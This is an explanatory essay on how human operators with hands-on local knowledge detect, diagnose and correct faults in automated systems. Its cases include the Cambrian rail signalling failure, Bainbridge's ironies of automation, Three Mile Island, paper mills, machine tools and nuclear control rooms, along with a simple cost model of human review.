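# How human operators with local, hands-on knowledge correct automated systems: cases from aviation and industry

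## What it takes for a person to correct a machine

Automatic systems fly airliners for most of a flight, keep refineries and power stations running steadily, and work out the speed limits that some train drivers see in their cabs. People still do the jobs that nobody has managed to automate, and they are supposed to notice when the machine goes wrong and correct it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have studied how well people do this for more than forty years, and have found that it varies a great deal with the machine, the person and what the person can see.

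*Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), an interim report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a train driver in Wales who told the signaller on 20 October 2017 that the speed limit on his in-cab display took no account of temporary restrictions. The line has no trackside signs for these restrictions; a computer at the control centre sends them to trains by radio. RAIB's final report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), traces the fault to the previous night, when the computer restarted itself without the list of restrictions. Seven were missing, all near level crossings where people need time to see a train coming. Three drivers had already travelled the line that morning and reported nothing. The fourth reported the problem only after his own train had run at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction.

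RAIB does not explain how he noticed, but he most likely knew the route, since the restriction had stood at that spot since 2014 and the rules required drivers to read a weekly notice of such restrictions. *Local knowledge* is knowledge of a particular plant, machine or route that people gain by working with it and often never write down. *Embodied knowledge* is skill and perception that people hold in their senses and movements, as when an operator judges a process by its sound, smell or feel, or by the force on a control.

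The usual name for this work is *supervisory control*, in which a machine runs the process and a person watches it and steps in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop where nine specialists tried to define it. In their strict definition, a computer controls the process through its own sensors and actuators, while the operator sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. They conceded that engineers knew little about how to divide the work between person and computer, or how errors arise between them, and that government and industry seemed bound to adopt the technology anyway.

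### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the argument that later writers keep returning to. Thinking mainly of process plants, she argued that designers see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate whatever they can. But designers make errors too, and those errors can become a major source of trouble in the plant. They leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

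Operators need skill at the controls to take over, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while with novices it swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a moment earlier. Because operators are called to take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than usual, even though theirs has faded.

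Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a plant behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace this. They also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before taking over. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day depended on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

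Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a source for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Automatic alarms can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that when a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be trusted. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

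Despite these problems, Bainbridge argued that a machine should shut itself down when doing so is simple and cheap. When a failure unfolds within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For cases between these two, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or practice on a simulator, though a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Operators get plenty of practice in a plant with frequent alarms, so the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely intervene, may require the most spending on training.

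Bainbridge reasoned from a fairly small number of studies, but later experiments support her central claim. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took over more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse once the automation failed. People who must take over a process they were only watching respond more slowly and less well, which is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for Bainbridge's ironies in three fields that depend on technology and found them still there, although they worked from published cases and could not say how common the problem was. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the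 Loop* (2026) extends the argument to people who supervise AI agents, claiming that the work of oversight makes them worse overseers.

### Detection, diagnosis, intervention

In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. A correction needs three of these: *detection* (noticing that something is wrong), *diagnosis* (working out what it is) and *intervention* (acting in time). Any of them can fail while the others succeed.

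On the Cambrian line, several people shared the work of detecting and correcting the fault. The driver noticed it, but too late for his own train. A technician at the control centre found that no train was receiving the restrictions, restarted the computer at around 10:11, and tried further resets without success. At about 11:51 the technician called the supplier's engineer. By then signallers and drivers were running the trains on spoken and written instructions, so they had a safe way of working before anyone had found the cause. Normal running resumed at 15:50, after staff had typed in every restriction again and a test train had confirmed them. The repair erased the records needed to establish the cause, so RAIB could only identify a corrupted database as the probable cause.

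In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the operators knew that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. This was an *alarm flood*, a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. A relief valve had stuck open, and it stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, draining cooling water from the reactor system. A panel light showed that the electric power that opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The water level in one tank was also rising, which they had learned to read as a sign of too much water in the system. So they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were needed. This was a *false override*, a human intervention that replaces a correct machine action with a wrong one.

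People can also blame themselves for a machine's mistake. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams controlled a simulated drone and photographed targets. One team member, secretly working with the researchers, posed as an AI that made mistakes such as misunderstanding requests. When part of a display failed, the human members passed each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, only badgering it worked, and many teams moved on without the photograph. Some participants decided that the mistake must be their own because they assumed the AI knew the task better than a beginner.

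Intervention can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. A driver whose car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there may understand what has happened, but *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no quick way to override the braking.

### How automation fails

What a person has to notice depends on how the machine has failed. In the simplest case, a part such as a sensor, motor or power supply breaks. Van Paassen and colleagues treat this as a failure of the automation, even though an engineer might not strictly count a sensor as part of it, because the operator sees the automation fail whether it stops helping or behaves wrongly.

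Automation can also work exactly as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee. When a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the flight-deck door opened by itself, as it was designed to when cabin pressure fails. It then slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. A self-test of the mechanism would have found nothing wrong. To recognize this sort of error, a person must know what the machine is for and see that its designers did not have the present case in mind.

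Some interfaces also hide what the machine is doing. An autopilot has many modes and switches between them under complicated conditions, often without a command from the pilot, and pilots commonly lose track of which mode is active. Van Paassen and colleagues class this as a failure of coordination between person and machine, and put trouble between automatic systems in a separate class. In the 2009 Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam, the automatic throttle wrongly entered a mode meant for the last moments of landing and reduced power, while the autopilot kept holding the aircraft to its flight path until the aircraft stalled.

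Real incidents can fall into more than one class. On the Cambrian line, software crashed, which is a broken part, and the control-centre display then kept showing the restrictions as if the software were still working. Cooke would also count some human slips that a product's name or training makes more likely, with Tesla's "Autopilot" as one example.

### When review pays

It is tempting to assume that adding a human check can only help. A little arithmetic shows when it does. Suppose that a machine carries out a long series of actions and a person reviews each one. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the person catches, and *f* the share of its correct actions that the person wrongly overturns. Review pays only if

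*e* · *d* · (cost of a missed error) > (1 − *e*) · *f* · (cost of a false override)

Human review is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Take a hypothetical machine that errs once in 1,000 actions, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct actions. Over 1,000 actions, the reviewer catches 0.8 errors on average and wrongly overturns about 10 of the 999 correct actions. Review is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 12.5 times as much harm as a false override. A missed error may well do thousands of times as much harm in a nuclear plant, but in a warehouse the ratio may be below 12.5.

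The table shows results under different assumptions. Its last column gives the break-even point, which is how many times worse a missed error must be than a false override for review to be worthwhile.

| Case | *e* | *d* | *f* | Errors caught per 1,000 actions | Correct actions overturned per 1,000 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 |
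| Less reliable machine | 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 8 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| More reliable machine | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 10 | 1,250 |
| Reviewer relies on the machine's faulty sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Rubber-stamping | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

Review is a hundred times harder to justify with the more reliable machine, even though the reviewer is exactly as good as in the worked example, because almost everything the reviewer overturns is correct. As the machine improves, the reviewer has to override it much more sparingly, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that the reviewer will also have fewer chances to practise.

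*Rubber-stamping* means approving what the machine proposes at nearly the same rate whether it is right or wrong. In practice *d* and *f* are then both near zero, and review changes almost nothing while still taking up somebody's time. The gap between *d* and *f* is therefore a better sign of a careful reviewer than a low *f* alone. A reviewer who rejected actions at random would have equal values of *d* and *f*, and would break even only at a cost ratio of (1 − *e*)/*e*, or 999 in this example, regardless of how often they rejected.

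An error counts towards *d* only if the person completes every step needed to correct it. If detection, diagnosis and intervention each succeed 90% of the time, given that the step before succeeded, *d* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. For *d* to reach 0.8, each step must succeed about 93% of the time. Sometimes a person can skip diagnosis, as when stopping a train is safe whatever the fault is, which is one reason an easy way to stop is so valuable.

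A reviewer's *d* and *f* can both change. Experimenters have measured two tendencies in the laboratory that lower *d*. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, and *automation bias* is using a machine's advice in place of one's own search for information. Automation bias leads to *omission errors*, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and *commission errors*, where a person acts wrongly because the machine advised it. On *f*, Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. The model also leaves out the effort of checking. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer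 as well.

Giving the reviewer the same bad information as the machine sharply lowers *d*, as the case of the Cambrian signallers shows. European rail standards grade safety functions from level 1 to level 4. Control of train speed had to reach level 4, but the unit that stored the temporary restrictions met only level 2, and its designers meant a human check to make up the difference. After each restart, signallers compared the restrictions on their screen with a printed list, and if the two matched they clicked a button to let trains run again. On the night of the failure the two matched because the screen still showed data from before the restart. RAIB found that one piece of software handled both the upload to the signalling computer and the signallers' display, and it had crashed. For this fault *d* was zero, however carefully anyone compared the two lists.

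The signallers lacked *independent evidence*, meaning information about the process that does not come through the sensor or computation that may have failed. The screen did offer a faint clue, because the markers for the restrictions reappear one by one after a normal restart but all at once in this failure mode. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for that. The drivers had better evidence in the weekly notices and their memory of the route, although RAIB warned that heavy reliance on the display may override what drivers remember. That may be why three of them reported nothing.

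Simon French, RAIB's chief inspector, concluded that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know. Without waiting for this, control centre staff now follow every such restart with a second one and check the restrictions against a separate logger that records traffic on the system's internal data lines.

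## Paper mills and assembly lines: what workers know by hand, ear and smell

Unlike the signallers on the Cambrian line, who had only a screen to go by, workers in pulp and paper mills used to have few instruments but could reach the pulp itself. In the early 1980s some mills moved these workers off the floor and into computer control rooms. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School studied what happened to their knowledge, and her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) is still the best-known account of such a change. According to Publishers Weekly's notice of the book, *In Age of Smart Mach*, the research took five years and covered eight organizations. Three of the workplaces were paper mills, including those she called Piney Wood and Tiger Creek, and she interviewed people from operators up to managers.

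### From the mill floor to the control room

At Piney Wood the operators sat in a carpeted room and read numbers, letters and graphics on computer terminals. Before the computers came, mill workers had judged pulp partly by feeling and smelling it. They rarely put this knowledge into words, and managers spoke of the "art" of running the plant.

Zuboff called this kind of knowledge *action-centred skill*. People learn and show it by doing the work, usually beside the equipment, and they need not be able to state what they know. An operator can feel that pulp is too wet without inferring it, but has to work out what a number on a screen refers to, how it relates to the other numbers and what to do about it. This requires what she called *intellective skill*, a combination of abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning.

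The change brought some gains. For *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones and a team of coders collected the passages behind the main claims of Zuboff's book. In one passage, operators who had learned what each number stood for then used the data to find trends and underlying causes that nobody could have touched or smelled. Zuboff expected this skill to become tacit too, with long practice.

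Many operators did not get that far. They felt they could no longer see or touch their work, and they mistrusted the data. Some also wondered whether they had done anything at all, since entering a command does not feel like turning a valve. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of the book, quotes someone who compared the change to driving down a highway with the lights out while another person pushed the accelerator.

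Other operators came to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognize a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens, according to The Christian Science Monitor. One of Zuboff's interviewees had a reason to stop looking, because anyone who followed the computer's instructions could leave the responsibility with the computer.

Distrust alone does not correct errors, because an operator who suspects every reading but cannot get at the pulp has no way to tell which reading is wrong. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, had already made this point about offices. She wrote that people find it hard to challenge information when they do not know how the computer produced it and have no experience of their own to judge it by. Some of the office workers she met made their own evidence. A bank's data analyst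 repeated the computer's calculations by hand, so her reports took almost twice as long. Staff at a bank branch kept writing paper tickets after the bank had put their accounts on a computer, because they wanted something they could put their hands on.

Some workers had another reason for not correcting the machine. At one plant, they argued that the new system had given them more responsibility and that they should be paid more for it. One of their responses was to ignore the data. An outsider who saw only the missed problems could easily have mistaken this for inattention or a lack of skill.

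Zuboff's interviews and observations show that both reactions occurred, but not how common either was or how many faults went unnoticed because of them. Later researchers did little to answer these questions. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles that cite the book in nine leading information-systems journals and found that 153 mention it only in passing. He called it remarkable that nobody had tested such a widely cited theory.

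### Hearing a paper machine go wrong

*Memories of a Dying Industry* (Krebs, 2017) is the best source for a closer look at the older skill. It describes Frogmore Mill in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London, where people still used that skill. The first commercial paper machine went into service there in 1804. By 2013, when Krebs, a historian of technology, stayed there twice, the mill was a working museum that made about 100 tons of craft paper a year. He watched Jim Patterson and Gary Fuller run a small 1902 machine, and interviewed them and a third paper-maker, Steve Fuller.

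In a paper machine, watery pulp flows onto a moving wire mesh, and suction boxes underneath draw out water until the fibres form a sheet. The sheet then passes over steam-heated cylinders and winds onto a reel. Patterson and Gary Fuller constantly walked up and down beside the machine, reaching between the hot cylinders to touch the paper, pulling handles and turning knobs.

If somebody refines the pulp too much, the fibres hold more water, so the suction boxes have to work harder and their steady drone gets louder. A paper-maker who knows the normal sound hears the change and goes to find its source. The paper-maker can also watch the *dry line*, partway along the mesh, where the glossy wet surface turns dull as the fibres begin to show through the water. This line moves forward if more fibre is flowing and the paper is getting heavier. But the change looks the same, Patterson said, if the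 weight is constant and the fibres are merely holding more water, so the paper-maker has to tell the two faults apart by sound.

Krebs uses a distinction drawn by two scholars of sound, Trevor Pinch and Karin Bijsterveld. People use *monitory listening* to detect whether something is wrong and *diagnostic listening* to work out what is wrong. Workers at Frogmore often did both at once, because a louder vacuum already pointed to wet pulp.

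At the dry end, the paper-makers worked mostly by touch. Paper that is too dry becomes brittle and picks up static. A thin spot in the sheet makes a rope-like pattern on the reel as it winds, and anyone walking past could feel the pattern with a palm or fingertips before it grew. Patterson used to read books on night shifts while he felt the reel and adjusted the air feeds around it. A foreman once caught him correcting a fault without looking up from his book.

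Testing paper by hand was useful because it was quick. The mill's test instruments were more accurate, but somebody had to take a sample away from the machine, and by the time the result came back "you had made 10 to 15 tons of rubbish". The paper-makers licked the paper to feel how fast it absorbed their saliva, which was a check on its *sizing*, the treatment that controls how paper takes up liquid. They treated this as a rough guide and did not use it to show that an order met a customer's specification.

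This knowledge took years to acquire and was hard to transfer to other people or machines. British paper-makers had no formal apprenticeship. They copied older colleagues, who seldom explained anything, and Steve Fuller estimated that training the senses took seven to ten years. Shifts that competed for production bonuses sometimes kept what they knew from each other. In the early 1960s Frogmore bought a new type of machine, the Rotiformer, and the mill's experienced crews wasted so much raw material on it that the mill gave it up about a decade later. Krebs attributes the losses to the crews' unfamiliarity with the machine, though bad design could also have caused them.

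Two of his stories are about people who moved to screens. In January 1985, Steve Fuller went to South Africa to help start up a huge newsprint machine with the latest controls and displays. He had watched engineers build it and knew where nearly every pump and motor was, and he found that the instruments extended his senses. Patterson described another start-up crew, which had trained only on a computer. One night a thin spot appeared on their control screen. The cause was a ridge in the wire, which Patterson said anyone with a couple of years on a paper machine would have recognized. The crew followed the manual and never left the control room to look. They had to wait for the day shift, when an experienced paper-maker shut the machine down and changed the fabric.

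The crew detected the fault with an instrument but could not diagnose it, because they could not connect the shape on the screen with a physical problem in a paper machine. This is therefore not a clear case of human senses beating instruments. Going to look might not have helped them much either, since they would not have understood what they saw. The story is also second-hand, from a man who did not regard that crew as real paper-makers.

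### Machine tools and car plants

Metalworkers describe their work in similar terms. *Computerized manufacturing and sensory perception* (Böhle, Milkau and Rose, 1992) is a study of skilled workers in German engineering firms who ran machine tools, some by hand and some under computer control. The workers said they could hear whether a cut was running smoothly, and that a gauge only confirmed what their hands had already felt. They also said every machine had its own quirks, even those that were supposed to be identical.

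Böhle and colleagues called this way of working *subjectifying action*. The worker uses several senses at once, goes step by step with the material's response to one cut guiding the next, and treats feeling as a source of information. The researchers contrasted this with *objectifying action*, which starts from measurements and general rules, and argued that neither is a primitive version of the other. An engineer can calculate the right cutting speed for a type of steel, while the worker finds out whether a particular bar can be cut at that speed on a particular machine.

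Computer control made it harder for workers to act on problems, as well as to notice them. On a manual machine, a worker who noticed a tool wearing out could slow the cut to spare it. On the computer-controlled machines in the study, the program fixed the speed in advance, and the worker could only switch off early. Workers therefore valued controls that let them vary the speed continuously. They also preferred a switch they had to hold down to one they pressed once, because they then knew that the machine's action matched their own.

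The new machines also had casings, which kept in noise, dirt and broken tools but hid the work. Some workers opened the casing to see better, which raised their risk of injury. Others listened harder. One said he monitored 60% by ear and at most 30% by sight, and that nothing could be done about the remaining 10%. These figures are his own unchecked guess, but workers and supervisors agreed that hearing tool wear in time still mattered.

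Managers can easily overlook this listening. A foreman told Böhle and colleagues that reading a newspaper at the machine did no harm, since it kept people alert while they listened. An employer may think the same worker is idle and give him a second machine to run, and then he can no longer listen properly to the first. Workers also said that nobody could learn the basics by working only on a computer-controlled machine, which is the same worry Bainbridge raised about the next generation of operators.

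Sabine Pfeiffer, a German sociologist of work, tried to measure how many jobs call for such skill, which quotations like these cannot show. In *The ‘Future of Employment’ on the Shop Floor* (2018), she built an index from 18 questions in a large 2012 survey of German employees. Three questions are about how often people solve problems and make decisions on the spot. Seven are about unpredictable situations, such as having to act without enough information. Seven are about recent changes at work that came with more stress. The last is about how long it takes to learn the job in the firm. Pfeiffer multiplies everything else by this answer, so a job with almost no learning period scores zero.

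Of the 17,479 people Pfeiffer could score, 74% scored above 0.5 on a scale that starts at zero, and 16.9% scored exactly zero. People with a vocational certificate averaged 0.54, those with a university degree 0.61, and technicians and master craftsmen 0.64, the highest of the groups. The average in mechatronics and automation was 0.71, but that figure is based on only 34 people. Pfeiffer contrasted these results with a well-known forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had given some machine-setting jobs a 98% chance of computerization because they assumed such work was routine.

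Pfeiffer's figures are good evidence that not all factory work is routine, but much weaker evidence that workers correct machines. The index relies on workers' own reports of what their jobs demand, and nobody observed whether they met those demands. A worker whose machine changed twice in two years, and who found this stressful, scores higher for it whether or not he ever caught a fault. Pfeiffer says the index does not predict which jobs machines will take over.

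One of her own observations comes closer. At a German car plant with one employee for every robot, a worker who supervised eight robots stepped in 20 to 30 times on a normal day. Some of these interventions dealt with disturbances, but most were meant to prevent them. The worker drew on knowledge of earlier breakdowns, of wear, and of how materials react to changes in temperature. If the interventions were necessary, this highly automated line ran smoothly because the worker kept correcting it. The plant's breakdown records would not show that contribution, because they would look the same if many of the interventions were unnecessary. The observation gives a count of interventions but no value for *d* or *f* in the earlier arithmetic.

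### How much of this can instruments replace?

Patterson described a former manager of Frogmore as "notoriously deaf". One day this manager walked into the noisy machine house and told Patterson that one particular bearing had failed, out of probably 200 or more on the machine. They examined it under a strobe light and found that it was damaged.

A blind guess would have had about one chance in 200 of being right, so if the story is accurate, the manager had almost certainly perceived something. Patterson thought it was vibration, and added that large plants now monitor this with a sensor on each bearing. The story is therefore poor evidence that human skill is irreplaceable. Sensors now do what the manager did, for every bearing, day and night, and a plant still has them after its experienced workers retire.

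Much the same has happened to other skills at the paper machine. After the 1950s manufacturers increasingly enclosed the drying section to save energy and keep workers' hands out, and newer machines run too fast for anyone to touch the sheet safely. Workers came to rely on displayed measurements instead of touch. Senior paper-makers resented this at first, partly because it put them on a level with beginners and partly because the early instruments were unreliable. According to Patterson, they accepted the instruments when they found that they made their lives easier, which suggests that the instruments captured at least some of what mattered.

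Workers' judgements also vary. One metalworker quoted by Böhle and colleagues said that everyone sees things differently, and that a person without the feel for it cannot see the fault. He meant this as praise for skilled workers, but it also implies that the quality of the check depends on who is on shift. None of these studies measured how often two experienced workers agree about the same reel of paper or the same worn tool.

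Nearly all the evidence comes from workers describing their own skill. Some were looking back over decades on a trade that had almost vanished from their valley, and Krebs shows how closely a paper-maker's self-respect was tied to his senses. They may be right about what they could do, but people are more likely to remember the night they heard a bearing failing than the nights they heard a false alarm.

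Despite these objections, workers with hands-on knowledge are still useful, most of all for diagnosis and for catching unforeseen faults. They are least useful for monitoring a known quantity that a sensor can track better. Engineers can fit a sensor for anything they know they need to measure, but somebody first has to discover that it matters. A person who walks past a machine every day may notice a smell or a rattle that no designer thought of, and can then go and look. Patterson's start-up crew had the measurement but still needed someone who knew what it meant. We need better data than people's memories to know how often workers catch unforeseen faults.

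To settle it, a researcher would record the instrument readings and alarms throughout. Workers would write down each suspicion, with the time and the part concerned, before anyone inspected the machine. Someone who had not seen their notes would then inspect the suspected parts and a sample of others. A worker would score a catch only for a real fault that the instruments had not yet shown. The researcher would also count the false alarms and the faults that everybody missed. The bearing story meets part of this standard, since the manager named the part before the inspection. But nobody recorded his other calls, and the bearing had no sensor to compare him with. Neither Krebs, Pfeiffer, nor Böhle and colleagues set out to run such a test.

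The car plant would be a good place for one. At 25 interventions a day, a single worker would supply about 500 cases in a month. But when a worker intervenes and no fault follows, nobody can tell whether there would have been one otherwise. Where the worst outcome is a spoiled part, the worker could sometimes write down the fault they expect, leave the robot alone and see what happens.

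## Nuclear control rooms: how operators find out what the displays do not show

Control-room operators know a nuclear plant mainly through instruments, because they can't feel the coolant as a paper-maker feels a reel of paper. A typical control room has about 3,000 indicators and controls (Boring, Mortenson and colleagues, 2022, *Humans with/as Big Data in Nuclear Energy*). Some of those instruments will be faulty on any given day, and others will show something odd but harmless. In the 1990s Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns sat in control rooms to find out how operators tell which readings matter.

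### Ordinary shifts

Researchers already agreed that monitoring a plant in an emergency is active work, but they tended to think of monitoring during normal operation as a *vigilance task*, in which a person watches for a rare signal. If that is right, Bainbridge's warning about how soon people stop watching effectively would apply to every uneventful shift.

The four researchers studied normal operations at two Canadian plants. Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* describes one control room as older, with almost all analogue, hard-wired instruments, and the other as newer and slightly more computerized. According to *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), the team observed and interviewed 27 operators for more than 200 hours, or roughly one shift per operator. They recorded established practices and looked for techniques that nobody had written down.

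*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) concluded that the hard part of monitoring is picking out the readings worth pursuing from a noisy background, and that operators have little trouble spotting one subtle sign on a quiet panel. Roth therefore describes monitoring as problem-solving.

*A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005) summarizes a research team's findings on why readings and alarms in nuclear control rooms were hard to interpret. Some component or instrument was always missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair, so operators could not easily say what a normal reading was. The alarm system did not account for circumstances, so a component under repair could set off the same alarm as one that had failed. Unlike an alarm flood, these nuisance alarms took up operators' time on ordinary days.

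Knowing what maintenance is under way helps operators a great deal in finding new faults. Suppose 40 readings look odd during a shift and one of them comes from a new fault. An operator who investigates one at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding it. If the operator knows that repair work accounts for 35 of the others, the chance rises to 1 in 5. The same knowledge can also mislead, because when a component under repair develops a second fault, the operator may attribute the reading to the repair.

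Operators collected this knowledge by talking to the outgoing crew at shift changes and reading logs and binders that covered the past several weeks. They also walked through the plant, which gave them context for interpreting the panels later. During the shift, they called colleagues out in the plant to ask about particular equipment. A person standing next to a pump can see and hear it, which gives the control room independent evidence when a gauge is in doubt.

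### Adapting the panel

Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, note that the Canadian operators also altered set-points and alarm levels. Designers intend an alarm limit to mark the point where something has gone wrong, but an operator who is having a tank filled could move the limit to just below the level he wants, so that the alarm reminds him to stop.

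Su and Yurcik mention that operators also made physical reminders for themselves. A note stuck beside a gauge or a recorder door left open can mark one instrument among hundreds as needing attention, so the operator does not have to keep it in mind. Operators found ways to reduce meaningless changes on the panel so that the remaining ones stood out.

Roth calls all this "finishing the design". The designers could not know which pump would be under maintenance on a given day, so the operators adjusted the control room to suit the plant as it was that day. The field studies show that operators at both plants did this, despite their different control rooms, but not how many faults the techniques helped them catch.

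### Going to look

Carvalho and colleagues watched a different set of operators, at a 1,350-megawatt plant on the coast of Brazil. The plant started up in 2000, but its owners had bought most of the instruments about 20 years earlier. Four analysts each followed one operator during a shutdown, tests and a restart, with video cameras in the room and recorders in the operators' pockets. They studied five crews, spending 24 hours in the control room and another 16 watching crews train on a simulator.

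During the restart, with the reactor at about a third of full power, a field operator walking through the plant saw that an auxiliary tank was leaking and phoned the control room. Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008) describe the case in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*. The control room had no alarm for the level in this tank, only a paper chart recorder on a side panel far from the main desk. If the level had fallen far enough, the reactor would have shut down automatically. After the call, the crew saw on the recorder that the level was dropping and discussed refilling the tank while they searched for the source of the leak.

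The information was already on the instrument, but nobody had a reason to check it until someone on foot gave them one. Field operators still make daily inspection rounds to catch such deviations, according to *Recommendations for Developing Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators’ Visual Inspection Rounds* (2025).

Boring and colleagues make the broader claim that operators often know when a plant is behaving unusually because of a component they suspect is degraded, but that plants rarely record this knowledge. They cite their own earlier work for this claim and give no count of cases. They suggest capturing the knowledge by having a computer log operators' checks, since repeated checks of one system may be a sign of trouble. The log would be dated, so it could also show whether operators became suspicious before the instruments showed a fault.

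Local knowledge can also be wrong. In another case from the Brazilian plant, the crew needed a boiler to supply steam after the shutdown. The paperwork correctly listed boiler 1 as ready, but the operator in charge of it had heard from field staff that there was scaffolding next to it. He doubted that it was available and chose boiler 2, which failed to start. The supervisor sent him to look at boiler 1, and half an hour later he came back and reported that the scaffolding was no obstacle.

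Such checks take time, and this plant made them harder than necessary. It banned radios and pagers because they might interfere with the instruments. To reach a field operator, the control room made an announcement over loudspeakers, and the field operator had to stop work and walk to the nearest phone. In some places nobody could hear the loudspeakers. The reactor operator also answered 30 phone calls in about two hours around the start of the shutdown. Only about 10% concerned something the operator needed, and about 40% had nothing to do with running the plant.

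### What computer displays changed

Vicente, Roth and Mumaw later observed eleven operators for about 88 hours at a newer plant with more automation and more computer displays. Their 2001 paper, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, reports that these operators used many of the same strategies as those in the older control rooms, but usually had to carry them out differently.

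According to *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, the new equipment required operators to know more about the interface, as opposed to the plant. A hard-wired panel has fixed instruments in fixed places, so operators have to add to it when they want something suited to the current task. A computer system can show far more than anyone needs, so operators have to narrow it down to what matters at the time. Operators at this plant also managed their workload to avoid taking on more than they could handle.

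Researchers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied this extra work, such as finding the right display and arranging the screens. They found evidence that operators were worse at their main job, monitoring and controlling the plant, when the interface took up their attention. An operator can see an old-fashioned panel at a glance from across the room, but can't see a reading on a closed screen until somebody thinks to open it.

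Computers can also make the job easier. Roth and O'Hara (2002), in *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, studied a conventional control room as it acquired advanced computer displays, and found that the displays supported the crews and reduced their workload in training simulations. The eleven operators worked at one plant in the 1990s, so their difficulties may have come as much from that plant's software as from computers in general. The question is more pressing now because some new plants have no hard-wired panel to fall back on for routine control. *Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room* (2024) describes a Finnish unit, connected to the grid in spring 2023, whose operators control the process through a fully digital interface.

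### When the indicators are false

A false reading that looks normal, unlike an odd one, gives an operator no reason to investigate. In the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, discovered in 2010, the software took control of the centrifuges and made the control room displays imitate normal operation.

Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested how two licensed operators handled faults with true and false indicators on a simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. One operator acted as supervisor and the other worked the controls. Both faults drained coolant from the reactor. In one, two valves that are normally closed opened over 20 seconds and stuck, so coolant at full pressure entered a system not built to withstand it. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The crew met each fault once with true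 indicators and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. The researchers mixed in other malfunctions so that the operators would not learn what to expect.

The core had enough cooling in every run. The researchers had expected false indicators to make the plant less safe, raise the crew's workload and lower their ratings of their own performance, but found no significant difference on any of these. With only two participants, though, a statistical test could have detected only a very large effect. The runs with true indicators also came first, when the operators were still having trouble finding the right panels, which probably made those runs seem harder than they were.

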